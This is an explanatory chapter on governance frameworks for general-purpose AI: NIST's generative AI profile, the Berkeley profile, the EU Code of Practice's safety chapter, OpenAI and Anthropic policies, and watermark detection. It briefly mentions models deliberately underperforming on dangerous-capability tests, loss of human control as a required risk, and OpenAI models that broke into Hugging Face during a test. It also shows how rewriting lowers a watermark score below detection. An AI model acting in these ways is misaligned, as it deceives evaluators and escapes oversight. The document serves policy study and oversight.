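Tests designed for fixed products are a poor fit for version B, the assistant the retail chain built on a rented language model. Since 2023, government agencies, researchers and AI companies have written documents specifically for general-purpose models and the systems that use them. Most of these documents list the risks to look for and describe how to organise the work, but leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

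### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as AI 600-1 or the generative AI profile, applies the agency's general framework to generative systems. It describes twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, and then suggests just over 200 actions. NIST offers one way of grouping the risks:

| Source | Risks |
|---|---|
| The model itself | Confident false statements (NIST calls this confabulation); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; untraceable third-party components |
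| Human misuse or misplaced trust | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; abusive images; disinformation; cyberattacks; over-reliance on AI |
| Wider effects | Environmental damage; infringement of intellectual property |

The twelfth risk, loss of privacy, belongs in all three groups.

Homogenisation matters for hiring, and the chain can't detect it by testing its own assistant. Suppose ten employers use ten unrelated tools, each with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rent the same model, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

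One action that AI 600-1 suggests for confabulation is to verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs, before release and during use. The chain could use the same check as for the GDPR's accuracy principle, comparing the lines that version B quotes with the CVs. The evidence is the list of quotations, the reviewers' decisions and the version of the model they tested. An auditor can repeat the check, but AI 600-1 sets no maximum error rate, so the chain sets its own, as it does under NIST's general framework.

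Parts of AI 600-1 are also out of date. NIST left out speculative risks from future systems and reported that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Ten months later, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help with biological weapons.

### What the Berkeley profile adds

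*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to developers of the largest models. Most of its authors work at the University of California, Berkeley. Version 1.1, from January 2025, updates a 2023 edition and includes actions from AI 600-1. It also covers models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and lists AI agents as a subject for later versions.

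The Berkeley profile sets out a minimum that every user should meet. Developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, check them before each major decision to continue developing or to release a model, and keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet. This is stricter than a general instruction to manage risk because developers must decide in advance what would make them stop, although they still choose the thresholds themselves.

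Barrett and colleagues also recommend that each organisation take responsibility for the risks it can assess best because it has more information or ability than the other organisations that supply or use the model. For version B, the AI company would test whether a model update changed how the model reads employment dates, and the chain would test how any such change affected its shortlists. But the profile has no official status, so the chain could demand this division of work only if its contract provided for it.

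### The legal position of the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of these models. Its safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

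By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges other ways of complying.

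Developers can rely on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But the Code brings no presumption of conformity, so it "cannot discharge a duty" (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Its own text states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance (EU Artificial Intelligence Act website). Signing can still help a company in a dispute, since the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account in enforcement (*The AI Act's GPAI Code*).

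The Code may keep this role for some time. The European Commission has listed ten subjects on which it requested standards, from risk management to conformity assessment. All concern AI systems or their providers, and none is specifically about general-purpose models. The list predates the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, so the Commission may have made a new request since. Even if it has, the slow progress of EN 18286 suggests that a standard for general-purpose models would take a long time.

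### The safety chapter, followed through one release

Suppose the AI company behind version B is preparing a new model with systemic risk. Under the Code (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), the company first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

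The company then identifies the risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and discrimination is among the examples it has to consider. But a tendency to mark down applicants with career gaps would probably not count, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even the simple classifier in version A had this fault.

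For each risk, the company analyses how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, so that testers can find abilities nobody predicted.

Next, the company defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. Suppose the company's highest tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can complete half of 40 simulated break-ins to a well-defended network. In the first test, the new model completes 14, or 35%.

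The Code also requires a safety margin, to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The company therefore treats 40% as its limit. Testers then give the model better tools and more time, and it completes 17 break-ins, or 42.5%, so the company has to add safeguards and reassess the model before releasing it. A competitor with a limit of 65% could release an identical model without those safeguards. It would have to justify its limit to the AI Office, but the Code has no figure that rules out 65%.

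The safeguards can include filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or limiting access to vetted customers. They must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

The Code's security rules are more specific. Developers must protect the model from theft by, at minimum, insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These rules come closest to setting a level of protection, because they define the attacker instead of letting the company choose a weak one. But they don't set a limit on how likely such an attack can be to succeed.

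Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report must include the relevant test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Five examples would more often than not miss a grading error that affected 10% of a test's outputs. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and should for any test the decision depends on.

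The company must also include in its report any available reports from independent evaluators, or explain why none took part. After release, it must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

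If the company later changes the model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. This would partly close the gap that lets an AI system change without a new conformity assessment. But the new assessment covers only systemic risks, so the chain would still need to repeat its own career-gap test.

The Code also sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover discrimination by version B after a model update, even if the developer hadn't identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

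METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template, based mainly on the safety chapter, for company frameworks. It warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This warning applies to the template, which has placeholder sections, and not to any company's completed framework.

### Making "clear responsibilities" checkable

Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that allocating these roles can structure internal oversight of decisions. Almost any organisation chart could be described as clear, so the Code adds conditions under which a company is presumed to have met this requirement.

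| Responsibility | Condition | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee or independent body oversees risk management | The committee's terms of reference and minutes |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the resulting risks | Job descriptions and records of decisions |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive monitors the risks and does not also run those activities | The organisation chart |
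| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the process is adequate | Audit plans and reports |

(The conditions are lighter for smaller companies.)

These conditions still contain loose terms such as "suitable" and "as appropriate". In October 2026, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It examines the wording of Commitment 8, the surrounding law and the purpose of each requirement, and notes how the requirements reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then uses this analysis to set out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities.

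For example, if the AI company's head of product also monitors the risks of its products, the company fails the third condition as written. A chief risk officer who reports to the head of product is a harder case. The wording doesn't expressly forbid it, but separating the two roles has little purpose if the person who wants to launch the model can overrule or dismiss the person who monitors its risks. A checklist could therefore cover who appoints the risk officer, who sets her pay and whether she can take a concern directly to the board.

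This makes Commitment 8 much easier to audit, but an assessor can confirm that the right executive approved the 40% limit for simulated break-ins without checking whether the limit is too high.

### Two companies' rules for biological weapons

Several AI companies had their own frameworks before the Code existed. In spring 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had similar thresholds for biological weapons but different rules for outside review and for changing the policy.

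| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stronger safeguards | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using such weapons |
| Tests | Automated tests, followed by deeper studies such as expert red-teaming | Expert testing and trials that compare people with and without the model |
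| Outside review | Third-party testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and it is feasible | A third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Who may change the rules | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The board, after consulting a trust that elects some of its members |

Because "meaningful" and "significant" have no numerical definition, each company also had to decide which test results would cross its threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high when people used its Claude Opus 4 model as when they had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both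 companies acted before they had proof of the danger, which counts in favour of their frameworks.

The rules for changing the policy are a greater weakness. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but customers can't rely on its framework staying the same.

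Outside review could become more common in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). As with the audits that Illinois will require, the usefulness of these audits will depend on how much the companies commit to, and therefore on who writes the control standards.

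### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

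The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. His firm represents AI developers before the regulator, so the account is first-hand but from the companies' side. He thinks the AI Office now expects developers to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way.

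The AI Office also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The chain could use the third if the AI company withheld documentation that the AI Act requires.

The case for such channels grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. But a regulator that relies on developers to report their own incidents will often hear about them late.

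Fines may take years. An October draft of the procedure would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies as a faster source of information.

Even with better access, the AI Office would still have trouble comparing what companies submit. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that developers pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as access for trusted users. If one developer reports that its model helped novices twice as much as a search engine, and another reports that experts rated its model "moderate", the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous.

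### Marks that anyone can test

Marks on AI-generated content are easier to check. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks on generated or altered images, audio, video and text. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on transparency, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses two complementary techniques, signed records under the C2PA specification and Google's SynthID watermarks.

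C2PA is an industry specification for recording where a file came from. Suppose the chain generates a picture of a shop assistant for a job advert. The image software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and verify the signature, and if someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the fingerprints won't match. The record is easy to lose, because it is attached to the file and a screenshot usually won't include it.

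A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In one well-known design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours the first group. If g of a text's n words come from the favoured group, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured group. If 140 do, the z-score is about 5.7, which ordinary text would reach by chance about once in 100 million times. If rewriting lowers the count to 112, the z-score falls to 1.7. About one ordinary text in 20 would score that high, so a detector set to avoid false positives would no longer flag the text as AI-generated.

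An assessor can test either technique without asking the developer how much risk it accepts. A laboratory could generate 10,000 images, compress and crop them, and count how many marks survive, then run 10,000 photographs through the detector and count the false alarms. A performance standard could then require, say, 99% detection after compression and no more than one false alarm in 10,000. The AI Act requires marks to be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, but sets no such thresholds.

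A limit for watermarking would be easier to agree on than one for cyberattacks or discrimination, because everyone can agree on what counts as a detected mark. But a mark shows only where content came from. An AI-written assessment of a job applicant could have a perfect watermark and still falsely state that she had been dismissed from a job.

### Speed, expertise and who writes the rules

The main advantage of a code over a formal standard is that it can be written and changed faster. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) points out that standards bodies take years. The experts who led work on the safety chapter finished it nine months after their appointment. They recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

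A code can also draw on people who know the technology well. Developers, campaign groups and independent researchers commented on several drafts of the EU code. A committee working only from published research would know much less about how companies test their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

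The same expertise creates a conflict of interest. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, described concern that the drafting bypassed the EU's normal lawmaking and involved people who worked, or had worked, for companies opposed to its digital rules. This does not prove that companies dictated the text. An industry submission objected to a draft's requirements on access for outside evaluators, but the final Code still requires free access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

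Industry's influence is easier to see in what the Code leaves open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes classifying these choices publicly while leaving developers free to make them. The Code already requires companies to justify their tiers and keep records of key decisions, so her objection applies most strongly to choices hidden inside a test method.

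For models that change every few months, a code was a better choice than waiting for a standard. Letting developers set all their own limits was harder to justify, because the Code's description of a well-funded attacker shows that its drafters could set a minimum when they wanted to. The AI Office could start by requiring every developer to run the same cyber test, with the same tools and time allowance. It would then know whether a company with a 65% limit was accepting more risk than one with a 40% limit, or had only tested its model on easier break-ins.
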